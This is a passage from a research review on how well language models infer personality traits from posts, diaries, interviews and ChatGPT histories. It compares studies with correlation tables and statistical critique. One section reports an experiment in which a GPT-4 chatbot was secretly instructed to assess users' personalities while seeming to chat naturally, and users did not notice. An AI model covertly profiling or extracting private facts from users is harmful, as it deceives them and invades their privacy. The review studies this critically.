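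| | GPT-4o, latest year | GPT-4o, both years | Both models, both years | Corrected for the questionnaire's noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .18 | .20 | .20 | .31 |
| Conscientiousness | .14 | .17 | .17 | .23 |
| Extraversion | .18 | .22 | .23 | .27 |
| Agreeableness | .11 | .12 | .14 | .24 |
| Neuroticism | .11 | .14 | .13 | .18 |

Adding a second year of posts helped more than adding a second model. The formula predicts this because the two models' scores correlated more strongly with each other (.72 on average, using both years) than either model's scores did from one year to the next. For extraversion, GPT-4o's correlations were .18 and .21 in the two separate years, and its scores for those years correlated at .57. The formula gives .22 for the average of the two years' scores, the same value Marengo and colleagues found.

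Treating strong agreement between models as a sign of accuracy is also risky. On extraversion, the two models' scores correlated at .83 with each other but only .23 with people's self-reports.

### Streams of thought and video diaries

The most favourable results come from a different kind of text. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) used seven commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude, to score transcripts for all five traits. One group of participants had recorded whatever was passing through their minds, and another had kept short daily video diaries.

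Wright and colleagues found that the models agreed with self-reports about as well as, or better than, several established benchmarks, including ratings by other people and by models trained for the purpose. Accuracy varied between models, and the average of their scores agreed best with the self-reports. In Connelly and Ones's pooled data, agreement with self-reports averages .35 for friends and .43 for family members. Agreement in that range would be clearly better than GPT-4's .31 on Facebook posts.

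The University of Michigan announced in *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* that the models' scores often matched self-ratings better than friends' or family members' ratings do. It also acknowledged that the study had not tested the models against friends or family. The comparison therefore relies on figures from other research, and the participants' own friends and relatives might have done better or worse than those figures suggest.

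The study was also small, with just over 160 people across both groups. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026) reports 108 people in the same diary sample, which would leave only 50 or 60 for the streams of thought. With 108 people, a correlation of .42 has a confidence interval from about .25 to .56. That range includes GPT-4's average of .31, so part of the apparent improvement over Facebook posts could be due to chance.

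According to the university, the scores also predicted people's emotions, stress and social behaviour, and whether they had received a psychiatric diagnosis or sought treatment. This is stronger evidence than agreement with a personality questionnaire alone, though diagnosis or treatment is fairly easy to predict when a diary mentions a therapist.

Ringwald and colleagues had six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, score the diaries for five kinds of psychological problem. These differ from the Big Five, though negative affectivity (a tendency towards distress) is close to neuroticism. The averaged scores correlated at .42 with people's own daily reports, ranging from .32 to .61 across the five kinds, with negative affectivity highest. Their correlation with interviews by trainee clinical psychologists was .54 for negative affectivity, but below .15 for antagonism (hostile or callous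 behaviour) and anankastia (rigid perfectionism). People's own daily reports matched the interviews no better on those two.

### Why the diaries gave better results

Questionnaire length can't explain why predictions from the diaries were more accurate than those from Peters and Matz's Facebook posts. Peters and Matz used a 100-item questionnaire, so its scores contained little noise. If its reliability was .90, a perfect questionnaire would have raised GPT-4's correlation from .31 to only .33. Length does help explain the low Italian figures, because Marengo and colleagues measured each trait with two questions. But even after they corrected generously for this, the correlations averaged only .25.

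Averaging across models explains some of the difference. If seven models agreed with one another as well as GPT-4o and Gemini did on the Italian posts, averaging them would raise r by about 15%. That would raise GPT-4's r from .31 to about .36, which is higher than the average friend's but lower than the average relative's.

Using a newer model seems to improve accuracy less than one might expect. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better on the Italian posts than the older models Peters and Matz used did on theirs, although the Italian users had posted less and the language was different. In *LEX-EC*, Harbison and Goel (2026) compared old and new models more directly by giving the same text to five models, from GPT-4o-mini (2024) to GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026), and found similar patterns of accuracy in all of them. However, several of the five are small, cheap models and none is among the strongest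 available at the end of 2026, so a larger model might still detect evidence that these missed.

The remaining possible explanation is what people wrote or said. For the diaries, the researchers asked people to spend about a minute on the most significant event of the day, including who was there, how they behaved and how they felt. In terms of Funder's four steps, this prompts people to describe behaviour relevant to their traits, whereas a status update might only report a football score. Each person recorded about 15 diaries of around 120 words, which gave the models about 1,800 words per person. If the models did better with these than with 3,400 words of Facebook posts, the content of the text must matter more than the amount.

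### Why private essays gave weaker results

Personal content alone does not seem to be enough for accurate scoring. Models have done poorly on a collection of about 2,470 essays from the 1990s, in which people wrote down whatever came into their heads for a fixed time, even though these essays are much like Wright and colleagues' spoken streams of thought. Harbison and Goel ran GPT-5.4-mini on the whole collection and found what they describe as weak evidence of personality. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, tested GPT-4 and four small open models on the essays, Facebook posts and Reddit posts, and found no combination of model and prompt that was consistently reliable. They also report that Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, reached correlations of .25 to .29 at best on the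 essays and a second data set.

Part of the problem is how these studies score the guesses. The essay collection records only whether each writer was high or low on a trait, and both Di Cursi and colleagues and Harbison and Goel asked the models for the same kind of answer. When both sets of scores are cut into two equal halves, the correlation becomes

r after cutting = 2 × arcsin(r) / π

so a model whose full scores would correlate at .42 with the questionnaire appears to reach only .28, and one at .31 appears to reach .20. Some of the contrast between "weak" results on essays and strong ones on diaries may come from this alone.

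The prompts also differed. Wright and colleagues asked the models to answer personality questions as the participant would, which is close to what a self-report measures. In their basic prompt, Di Cursi and colleagues told the model that it was judging "the content of the text, not the person". A model following this instruction should rate a calm paragraph as calm even if an anxious person wrote it. Their longer prompt, which added descriptions of each trait, produced fewer unusable answers, but with it the models labeled traits as present too often.

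Each essay was also written in one sitting, so the writer's state that day could affect all of it. The diaries covered two or three weeks, and using fifteen of them averages out good and bad days, just as using ten chunks averages out less informative posts.

The timing of the questionnaire can matter too. Ringwald and colleagues' correlation of .42 was with reports that people made on the same days as their diaries. The average correlation with a questionnaire from the start of the study was only .28, so some of what the models detected was probably specific to the diary period. The scores measured psychological problems, which may fluctuate more than the Big Five, but the same effect could raise the correlation in any study that compares diaries with self-reports from the same period.

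The choice of participants may also have helped. The researchers recruited diary participants so that about half had received mental health treatment. Such a group probably varies more in neuroticism than the general population, which makes people easier to rank. If the spread were 20% wider than usual, a correlation of .31 would become .36 with no improvement in the model.

The higher agreement probably comes mainly from personal content spread over many days, with averaging across models adding a little. This is a judgment based on comparing studies that differ in almost every respect. To settle it, researchers would need diaries and Facebook posts from the same people, scored by the same models with the same prompt.

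### What the models pick up from the text

To test which words the models' guesses depended on, Harbison and Goel masked words about topics and demographics and asked the models to guess again. This left mainly grammatical words such as "I" and "the", emotional words, and words about thinking. Some links between the guesses and questionnaire scores weakened, while others remained detectable. So the models can get some information from how people write, as well as from what they write about.

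Topics mattered more in a set of 226 introductions that graduate students had posted on a course forum. The posts averaged 89 words and followed a template covering hobbies, location and an interesting fact. The models' guesses about extraversion were related to the students' own scores, but less so after the topics were masked. Hobbies such as team sports and karaoke may reveal more about extraversion than frequent exclamation marks do.

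The shortest texts were single Facebook statuses, averaging 17 words, from 164 people. The models found little stable evidence of any trait in these statuses. The posts Peters and Matz used were about the same length, so their results depended on having many posts from each person.

Training can still help even when there is plenty of suitable text. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* examined a large sample of written answers to open-ended personality questions and found the lowest agreement with self-reports for zero-shot models, and higher agreement for models fitted more closely to the task. Wright and colleagues compared their results with benchmarks for trained models and had far too few participants to train a good one on their own diaries, so the two sets of findings are compatible. An employer with thousands of scored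 answers would probably get better results by training a model, but someone who has only a single stranger's diary has to rely on a prompt.

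## Personality from interviews and chatbot conversations

The people in the Facebook and diary studies had finished writing or talking before any model analyzed their words. A chatbot can ask questions, so if someone's messages give no hint of how they handle stress, it can bring up the subject. Steering a conversation so that the person reveals something relevant to a trait is called elicitation, and it makes the first of Funder's four steps more likely to happen.

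### One model with three instructions

In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) measured the effect of elicitation in a randomised experiment. They recruited 600 Americans online, of whom 566 remained in the final sample. Each person sent 15 messages to a chatbot running on GPT-4 and then filled in the 60-item BFI-2. Participants knew they were talking to an AI but not what the study was about.

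The chatbots differed only in a short instruction that users couldn't see. The first was to hold a natural conversation while secretly working out the user's Big Five traits. The second was to get to know the user as if they were meeting for the first time. The third was just "You are a helpful assistant", which imitates ChatGPT's default behaviour.

Peters and colleagues also asked half the users to chat as they would with a person they had just met, and the other half to use the chatbot as they normally would, including for tasks and questions. Combining these instructions with the ones given to the chatbot produced six groups of about 94 people each.

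After each conversation, GPT-4 read the transcript and rated the user from 1 to 5 on each trait. It did this three times, and the final score was the average. These are the correlations with the users' own questionnaire scores:

| | Assessing: chat | Assessing: free use | Getting to know: chat | Getting to know: free use | Assistant: chat | Assistant: free use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .34 | .48 | .17 | .32 | .20 | .02 |
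| Conscientiousness | .33 | .38 | .23 | .07 | .00 | .06 |
| Extraversion | .59 | .50 | .26 | .11 | .10 | .09 |
| Agreeableness | .47 | .25 | .37 | .18 | .21 | .18 |
| Neuroticism | .46 | .64 | .22 | .27 | .13 | .19 |
| Average | .44 | .45 | .25 | .19 | .13 | .11 |

Averaged over both groups of users, the correlation was .443 for the chatbot that was secretly assessing people, .218 for the one getting to know them, and .117 for the assistant. At these correlations, GPT-4 would place people in the correct half of the population 65%, 57% and 54% of the time.

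### What the questions added

This is much better evidence about how much content matters than the comparison between diaries and Facebook posts, which differed in almost every respect. Here the same model scored every transcript with the same prompt, everyone took the same long questionnaire, and participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot. The difference in accuracy must therefore come from what people said, which depended on what the chatbot asked.

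The users' instructions made no significant difference to accuracy. When the chatbot's task was to assess personality, it did so about as accurately for people who could use it for anything they liked as for people who had agreed to chat, apparently because it managed to steer the conversation in both cases.

The chatbot that was getting to know people averaged .218, well below the .31 that GPT-4 reached with 200 Facebook posts per person. Like the assessing chatbot, it asked personal questions, and users rated its questions slightly higher. But small talk can easily stay on someone's job, pets and home town, which reveal little about how organised or anxious they are.

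The assessing chatbot did about as well as family members, who average .43 in Connelly and Ones's pooled data. It slightly outperformed the trained model for Facebook posts, which reached .41 at best. Peters and colleagues present this as an advance on earlier work with fixed texts. That is fair for the assessing chatbot, though its margin over the best trained model is small.

However, the chatbot's task may have been easier than it seems, because it could ask people about their traits directly. If it asks whether someone enjoys parties, the answer is close to a questionnaire response about extraversion. To that extent, the correlation measures how consistently people describe themselves when asked twice within 20 minutes. The scores are no less useful for this, but they come partly from self-reports, whereas a model reading old posts has to infer traits from behaviour.

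The results for single traits are imprecise. For example, the .25 for agreeableness has a 95% confidence interval from .05 to .42, so the gap between it and the .47 in the neighbouring group is weak evidence of a real difference.

The same caution applies to the assistant. Four of its ten correlations were significantly above zero, but Peters and colleagues used a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-sided one. Only one of the ten has a two-sided confidence interval that excludes zero. Still, nine of the ten are positive, which would be unlikely if the conversations contained no information about personality. Ordinary requests for help probably reveal something about personality, but very little in 15 messages.

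The participants were also paid to use the assistant, so many had to think of something to ask. Peters and colleagues suggest that people with a real problem might reveal more about their lives. People's own chat histories are the obvious data for testing this.

### Ranking people is easier than scoring them

GPT-4 rated people much lower than they rated themselves. On a scale from 1 to 5, its scores across all six groups were about 0.4 points lower for openness, 0.8 for agreeableness, 1.0 for conscientiousness, 1.2 for extraversion and 1.6 for neuroticism. A company that took the neuroticism scores literally would think its users were much calmer than they reported being.

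Errors of this kind don't affect correlations. An operator with scores from many users could correct for them by comparing users with one another, but someone with a single transcript could not.

Peters and colleagues also compared accuracy between gender, age, race, education and income groups. Of the 25 comparisons of correlations, two were statistically significant, both for income. GPT-4 ranked people earning under $50,000 more accurately than higher earners on conscientiousness (correlations of .24 and .06) and agreeableness (.32 and .14). About one in 25 comparisons would be significant by chance, so this is weak evidence of any difference.

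### What the users noticed

Users found the assessing chatbot pleasant to talk to, even though it kept steering the conversation towards their character. On a 7-point scale, they rated the conversation 5.8 for pleasantness on average, compared with 6.0 for the chatbot that was getting to know them and 5.6 for the assistant. Peters and colleagues found no systematic difference between the assessing chatbot and the one getting to know users on any of six ratings, which also covered how natural, engaging and humanlike the conversation was. Users rated the assistant best only for its answers.

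So users can't tell from a pleasant conversation that the chatbot is assessing them. However, none of the six questions asked whether people had suspected this, so some may have guessed and not minded. Peters and colleagues recommend rules requiring operators to identify artificial agents and disclose what they infer about users. The same technique can also draw out private facts, such as where someone lives, which are easier to act on than a trait score.

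### Asking openly

A small study from the University of Tartu suggests that personality assessment needn't be hidden from participants. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) told participants that they were testing AI personality profiling. Each participant had 20 short chats with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, four for each trait, and then completed the IPIP-50, a free questionnaire with ten items per trait.

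Each chat began with a set question, such as where the person would like to travel or how they had handled a recent mistake. The model could ask a follow-up if the answer was vague, but it had instructions to keep each chat brief. A separate model then read all 20 transcripts and scored the traits. Matšenas and colleagues separated the chatting from the scoring so that an early impression of the person wouldn't influence later questions.

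The correlations with the questionnaire were .58 for extraversion, .46 for openness, .44 for neuroticism, .42 for conscientiousness and .38 for agreeableness. The average, .46, is almost the same as for GPT-4's secret assessments. But only 33 of the planned 100 people took part, so even for extraversion the confidence interval runs from about .30 to .77, and the true correlation for agreeableness could be close to zero.

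Some of the questions were similar to questionnaire items, even though Matšenas and colleagues had tried to limit the overlap. For example, one question was about how people feel about being the centre of attention, which the IPIP-50 also covers. The transcripts may therefore have contained a few of the questionnaire answers almost word for word.

The study's measure of error is also weaker than it sounds. Matšenas and colleagues used paired t-tests, which check whether the average score from the chats differs from the average score on the questionnaire. The averages differed significantly for agreeableness and extraversion but not for the other three traits, whose scores the researchers call "statistically equivalent". But failing to find a difference among 33 people doesn't establish that there is none. The averages can also match when individual scores are badly wrong, if overestimates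 and underestimates cancel out. The averages differed significantly for extraversion even though it had the best correlation, but not for openness, which had a lower one. Mean absolute error, the average distance between a person's two scores, would have been more informative.

Participants rated both profiles about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, with no significant difference between them. These ratings aren't strong evidence that either profile is accurate. Scores from the chats and the questionnaire correlated at .38 to .58, so they must have differed noticeably for some people, and the two profiles can't have described those people equally well.

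### Interviews that revealed little

The strongest contrary evidence comes from a series of studies at Kent State University. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used 555 interviews with American adults from research on how people cope with difficult events, such as illness or stress at work. The participants had taken the BFI-10, a ten-item personality questionnaire, in the same session, and 518 had usable scores.

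The interviewers asked participants to describe the previous day, a recent difficult experience, how they had coped with it, another unpleasant event and a positive one. Participants talked for about 15 minutes in total, and the transcripts averaged nearly 3,000 words. That is far more than 15 chat messages are likely to contain, so if too little text were the only problem, a model should have done well on the interviews.

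Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 Mini and two open 70-billion-parameter models, one from Meta's Llama family and one from DeepSeek. They asked the models to predict the answers to the ten questionnaire items and, separately, to score the five traits. The highest correlation in the study was .27, for the item "tends to be lazy". The highest for a trait was .25, for conscientiousness, and no model exceeded .15 on any other trait. All three models had slightly negative correlations on the item about being outgoing and sociable.

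The models' scores were still very repeatable. When the researchers ran a model three times on 50 of the interviews, shuffling the order of the text, its trait scores had reliabilities between .81 and 1.00, where 1 means identical scores. Someone who checked a product by running it twice would find it consistent, even though its scores were almost unrelated to people's own answers.

An earlier study by the same team, *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), found much the same with 102 interviewees, 94% of them men, with correlations from -.09 to .20 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless concluded that asking for the ten item scores first improved accuracy, because they judged the models mainly by the average difference from people's own scores. Like the t-tests in Tartu, this measure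 can give good results even when the individual guesses are wrong.

### Newer models, reasoning and training

One possible fix is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a researcher asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Zhu and colleagues asked the model to summarise the emotional tone, list clues to each trait and then justify the scores, but found little benefit. However, the two trait prompts printed in their paper are nearly identical, and the one meant to ask for scores directly also includes all three steps, so the comparison as described was unlikely to show a difference.

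A follow-up, *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025), gives a direct prompt that only asks for scores. It reports an average correlation of .10 for direct prompting and .08 with reasoning. If the team used the prompt as printed, the original conclusion holds.

The follow-up also tried training on the interviews. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's internal weights using examples with known answers, and Zhu and colleagues did this with RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, and with a newer Llama model that has 8 billion parameters. They also turned each transcript into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fitted a regression to those numbers. The fine-tuning columns below are averages over the three settings they tried:

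| | GPT-4.1 Mini, direct | GPT-4.1 Mini, reasoning | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Fine-tuned Llama | OpenAI embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .02 | .05 | .23 | -.04 | .05 |
| Conscientiousness | .25 | .24 | .09 | .03 | .07 |
| Extraversion | .04 | .01 | .16 | -.07 | .09 |
| Agreeableness | .13 | .13 | .13 | .04 | .12 |
| Neuroticism | .07 | -.01 | .22 | .07 | -.05 |
| Average | .10 | .08 | .17 | .01 | .06 |

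The best result was .255, for openness with RoBERTa. RoBERTa's results were mostly positive, so training may have helped somewhat, but 518 people are too few to train a model well. The models trained on Facebook posts learned from tens of thousands of people. Matšenas and colleagues cite InterviewBERT, a model built with text from more than three million job interviews, which averaged .37 on a similar set of traits. The poor results from fine-tuning therefore don't prove that interviews contain no evidence of personality.

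Using a newer model didn't help either. The journal version of the interview study, *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), added GPT-5-Mini, and the maximum correlation was still .27. Agreement between models on traits ranged from .54 to .76 with the direct prompt but fell to between .11 and .34 with reasoning, apparently because each model reasoned its way to different conclusions about the same person.

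### Why the interviews did so poorly

GPT-4 averaged .44 after 15 messages of elicitation, while GPT-4.1 Mini averaged .10 after a 15-minute interview. Part of the gap comes from the questionnaires. The formula for attenuation gives the expected correlation if the elicitation study had used the BFI-10 instead of the BFI-2:

.443 × √(.53 / .80) = .36

The .80 is the BFI-2's retest reliability, and the .53 is the BFI-10's lowest retest reliability among the college students. With the better figure of .75, the correlation would be .43, which is almost unchanged. The short questionnaire therefore accounts for at most about a quarter of the gap.

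The interview topics probably account for more. A firefighter in the study talked about a morning with two sons, half an hour playing outside, the gym, a stressful first big fire as a lieutenant, and delivering a baby in the early hours. It would be hard to tell from this whether the speaker is imaginative or tidy. The interviewers wanted to know how people were coping, and they kept to a script instead of following up on signs of a trait.

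In the chatbot experiment, changing the instruction from assessing people to getting to know them halved the correlation, with everything else held constant. If the interviews were about as revealing as those get-to-know-you chats, the expected correlation with BFI-10 scores would be between .18 and .21, much closer to the .10 that GPT-4.1 Mini reached.

Events can also mislead a model when they are unusual for the person. Zhu and colleagues describe a participant who had just had an unusually sociable week of recruitment events, group activities and time with friends. The model rated this person's extraversion 4.5 out of 5, but their own score was 2.0. The video diaries were also about events, but they covered two or three weeks, so a single busy week would have affected the ratings less.

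The researchers may also have removed some of the evidence. According to the journal version, they deleted punctuation and "stopwords" from the transcripts, using a standard list from the NLTK programming library. Stopwords are common words that word-counting programs often ignore, and this list includes "I", "my", "very" and "not". "I was not nervous" would reach the model as "nervous". Language models are built to read ordinary sentences, so this step has no obvious benefit, and it could reverse the meaning of the statements that matter most. Harbison and Goel's masking test also suggests that small grammatical words carry some information about personality.

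The deleted words might help explain the extraversion result, which is the strangest. Extraversion is usually among the easiest traits to judge, even from writing alone, so a correlation of .04 from 3,000 words is suspiciously low. Running the same models on the original transcripts would be inexpensive and would show how much of the failure came from the deletions.

Longer transcripts seem to help only up to a point. With only the first 100 words of each interview, most correlations were below .06. They were highest with the first 1,000 words, at about .22 for agreeableness and .21 for conscientiousness. The rest of the transcript, which was more talk about the same five events, added nothing.

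The results were most likely low because the interviews covered the wrong subjects and the models read flawed copies of them, with the short questionnaire lowering the results a little further. The Kent State studies are good evidence that a long conversation isn't always enough for a model to infer personality, but much weaker evidence about what a model could learn from an interview designed for that purpose.

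### The two-hour interviews

A much higher figure, often cited in discussions of AI and personality, comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). For the study, an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for two hours each. It followed a script by sociologists that covers people's life stories and views on current issues but not their personality traits, and it could add its own follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words.

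The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model, GPT-4o, and told it to answer questions as that participant would. They call this a generative agent. Each agent filled in the BFI-44, an older 44-item version of the Big Five questionnaire, and the researchers calculated its trait scores from the answers. The real participants took the questionnaire twice, two weeks apart.

The agents' trait scores had an average correlation of .78 with the participants' own. The participants' two sets of scores correlated at .95 with each other. Dividing the agents' result by the participants' own consistency gave a normalised correlation of .80.

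The agents' correlation was .78, but later accounts have confused it with the other two figures. Matšenas and colleagues give it as .95, which is the participants' agreement with themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* gives "80% correlation", which is the normalised figure.

Even the correct number isn't comparable with the others in this field. Most studies test whether the model ranks people correctly on each trait. Park, Zou and colleagues instead correlated the agent's five trait scores for each person with that person's own five, then averaged the correlations across people. This measures how well the agent predicts which of a person's traits are higher than others, and a guesser can do well on it without knowing anything about the person.

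Most people describe themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, for example. Suppose a guesser gives the same five scores to everybody, and compare them with one invented person's answers:

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess for everybody | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| This person's scores | 3.4 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

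The correlation between the two rows is .78. The guess would do worse for someone with an unusual profile, but it would do well for many people, even though it doesn't distinguish between them. The participants' .95 suggests the same thing because it is far above the longer BFI-2's retest reliability of .80 when researchers compare people on one trait at a time.

The paper's comparisons between agents are therefore more useful than the .78. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached a normalised correlation of .55. Agents given a short paragraph in which the person described themselves reached .75, close to the .80 from the full interview. The interview agents also had smaller errors on the 1-to-5 scale than both other groups, and the differences were statistically significant. So the interviews added information about individuals, but a short paragraph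 was enough to get most of the headline correlation.

The interviews also made accuracy more even across groups. When agents were given only demographic descriptions, the correlation differed by .165 between the political groups they matched best and worst. With interviews, the difference fell to .063. An agent given only the description "conservative man of 50" has to rely on a stereotype, which fits some groups better than others.

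Two further tests suggest that the agents relied more on what people said than on how they said it. The agents' normalised accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, fell from .85 to .83 when GPT-4o reduced the interviews to bullet points, which removed the speakers' style. It was still .79 when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript. Park, Zou and colleagues report similar patterns for the Big Five.

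A later revision of the paper used Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and dropped 27 survey questions that nearly repeated something from the interview. The interview agents matched 69.4% of people's survey answers, compared with 68.9% for GPT-4o on the original questions. The dropped questions were probably easy, so the newer model may have improved by more than this 0.5-point difference. Also giving the model people's answers to other survey questions raised its accuracy to 72.8%.

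## Personality and demographics from people's own ChatGPT histories

When Peters and colleagues had people chat with an ordinary assistant, GPT-4's ratings correlated with self-reports at only .117. But those people were in a paid study and sent 15 messages each. A real chat history can contain hundreds of messages about problems the person had. ChatGPT lets users download their histories, so researchers can ask people to donate them.

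### How people donate their chats

The donors of chat histories in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) came from Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each donor downloaded their complete history with ChatGPT's export feature, uploaded the file and answered a short survey about their age, gender and country. Software then deleted account details and replaced names, places and phone numbers in the messages with generic labels.

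By February 2026, 1,252 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had donated 202,590 conversations. The researchers removed the shortest histories, which left 1,057 people. The median person had sent 427 messages in 75 conversations, and a quarter had sent more than 1,200 messages. The files also contain the notes ChatGPT saved about each user, over 95% of which it saved without being asked.

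The main advantage of donated histories is that people wrote them before they knew of any study. The main drawback is that donors choose to take part, and people with the most to hide presumably decline. In this group, 77% of donors were under 35, and the donors were more comfortable with technology and English than most people in their countries.

Chat histories also contain a lot of text that isn't about the user. According to the news site stol.it, 28.1% of ChatGPT conversations are requests to improve or adapt a text, which somebody else may have written. Another 24% are searches for information. Only 1.9% are about relationships or personal reflection.

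### How much people reveal

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, used the same donations to measure how often people mention something personal. They used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to check 1.24 million messages for twenty categories of personal information, and found at least one category in 34.5% of the messages.

That figure depends on a broad definition. The prompt instructed the model to assume that users ask about things that concern them, and that any question could be an implicit disclosure. For example, the model counted a message about blocking advertisements in Firefox under lifestyle and habits.

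| Category | Share of personal messages |
|---|---|
| Job and education | 25.1% |
| Lifestyle and habits | 18.7% |
| Mental state, personality and mood | 11.6% |
| Location and mobility | 11.0% |
| Political views | 1.5% |
| Age | 1.5% |
| Gender | 0.3% |

People rarely state their age or gender outright, and they don't often discuss their state of mind. Messages about state of mind make up 4% of the total, or about 17 of the median user's 427 if everyone discussed it at the same rate. This makes the histories less promising for inferring personality than the total number of messages suggests.

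The median user was 14% of the way through their history, or around 60 messages into a typical one, when the researchers' filter first flagged a message as personal. That would be nearly impossible if a third of every user's messages were personal. Either a minority of heavy users account for much of the 34.5%, or the two figures count different kinds of disclosure. Users kept revealing personal information nearly as often in the second half of their histories as in the first, which contained 52% of a person's flagged messages on average.

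### A 44% gain over the baseline

The largest test of personality inference on real chats comes from ETH Zurich. In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users and used their answers to a personality questionnaire as the true scores. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, to sort people into three levels on each trait.

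This model was trained for the task, so its results aren't evidence about zero-shot inference. It is also very small by current standards and can process only a few hundred words at a time. But it could learn from examples what an extravert's requests to ChatGPT look like, whereas a general model has to infer this without them.

The main result is a 44% relative improvement over the baseline in accuracy for extraversion, in chats about relationships and personal reflection. This can't be a gain of 44 percentage points, because *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026), a Euronews report, gives the model's best accuracy as 61%. A 44-point gain would put the baseline at 17% or lower, which is worse than picking one of three levels at random.

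If the three levels were equally common, the baseline would be one third, and the accuracy would be

1/3 × 1.44 = 48%

If one level was more common than the others, the baseline and the accuracy could both be higher. But the maximum accuracy was 61%, so the baseline can't have been above 61 / 1.44 = 42%. The model therefore assigned between 48% and 61% of cases to the correct level, and probably 48% if the baseline was random guessing.

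To compare this with the correlations in other studies, suppose that the guesses and the questionnaire scores both follow the bell curve and that each set is cut into three equal groups. The expected accuracy is then:

| r | Correct level out of three |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| .12 | 37% |
| .30 | 42% |
| .47 | 48% |
| .74 | 61% |

An accuracy of 48% corresponds to a correlation of about .47, which is as good as GPT-4's result when it secretly assessed people. However, the 48% was for one trait, extraversion, on one favourable topic, and the best of many results is usually partly luck. If researchers tried 50 combinations of trait and topic, with 100 test cases each, and the model guessed at random, the best of the 50 would still typically reach about 44%. The true figure for extraversion is therefore probably somewhat below 48%, though probably still above chance.

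The 61% accuracy is even less likely to reflect as much predictive skill as it suggests. If the groups were equal in size, it would require a correlation of .74, close to how well people's scores agree when they take a good questionnaire twice. More likely, the groups were unequal and always guessing the largest one would already have scored well.

News reports disagree about which traits were easiest to infer. Desmarais lists agreeableness and emotional stability as the easiest and conscientiousness as the hardest. RBC-Ukraine's *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (2026) lists extraversion and neuroticism as the easiest. Both include neuroticism, since it is the reverse of emotional stability. They may differ on the other trait because one ranked traits by accuracy and the other by improvement over the baseline, and these rankings can differ when the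 groups are unequal in size.

According to RBC-Ukraine, extraversion was easier to infer from conversations about relationships, and conscientiousness from conversations about religion. The link between relationships and extraversion makes sense, since people describing their friendships say how much time they spend with others. Inferences were also more accurate with longer chat histories, as they were with longer histories of Facebook posts.

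The best topic, relationships and personal reflection, is also rare. The 668 users donated an average of 93 chats each, so if 1.9% of those were on this topic, the average person had fewer than two. The headline result therefore applies much more to people who confide in ChatGPT than to those who use it for spreadsheets. Cögendez and colleagues conclude only that the models beat random guessing "in multiple cases", so in others they presumably didn't.

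### Personality without training

There is very little evidence on zero-shot personality inference from real ChatGPT use. In *ChatGPT 4 and personality prediction*, Eslami, Cheetham and Valizadeh gave GPT-4 the messages that 36 people had written over 12 weeks of normal use, and compared its scores with the participants' own scores on a Persian version of the ten-item BFI-10. The correlations were .40 for neuroticism, .20 for openness, .17 for agreeableness, .14 for conscientiousness and .03 for extraversion, an average of .19.

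Only the figure for neuroticism was statistically significant. With 36 people, its 95% confidence interval runs from about .08 to .64. The average is a little higher than the .117 from 15 messages with an assistant, but the difference could easily be chance. GPT-4's scores clustered near the middle of the scale, so it overestimated people with low scores and underestimated those with high ones.

Eslami and colleagues report that GPT-4 was more accurate for conscientious people, perhaps because their writing is more consistent. However, a sample of 36 people is far too small to compare accuracy between two subgroups.

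Other evidence suggests that people's lasting characteristics affect how they use ChatGPT. Li, Ngo and colleagues combined a survey of 168 users with 19,930 messages from their histories. Users with high attachment anxiety, a tendency to worry about being abandoned or unloved, engaged with ChatGPT more emotionally and trusted it more. This suggests that chat histories contain some evidence of such traits, but it doesn't show that a model could find enough to judge one person.

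No published study appears to have tested a current frontier model on donated histories and checked the results against questionnaire scores. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) came close in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* They had a model draw conclusions about 18 people, including their psychological traits, from their own ChatGPT histories. But they asked how the participants felt about 215 of these conclusions and didn't compare them with questionnaire scores. The participants were mostly curious, and when they were uncomfortable, it was often because a conclusion misrepresented them.

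It is therefore unknown how well the best models of late 2026 can infer personality from someone's chat history. A long history covers many days, as the video diaries did, but that helps only if the person talks about themselves.

### Country, gender and age

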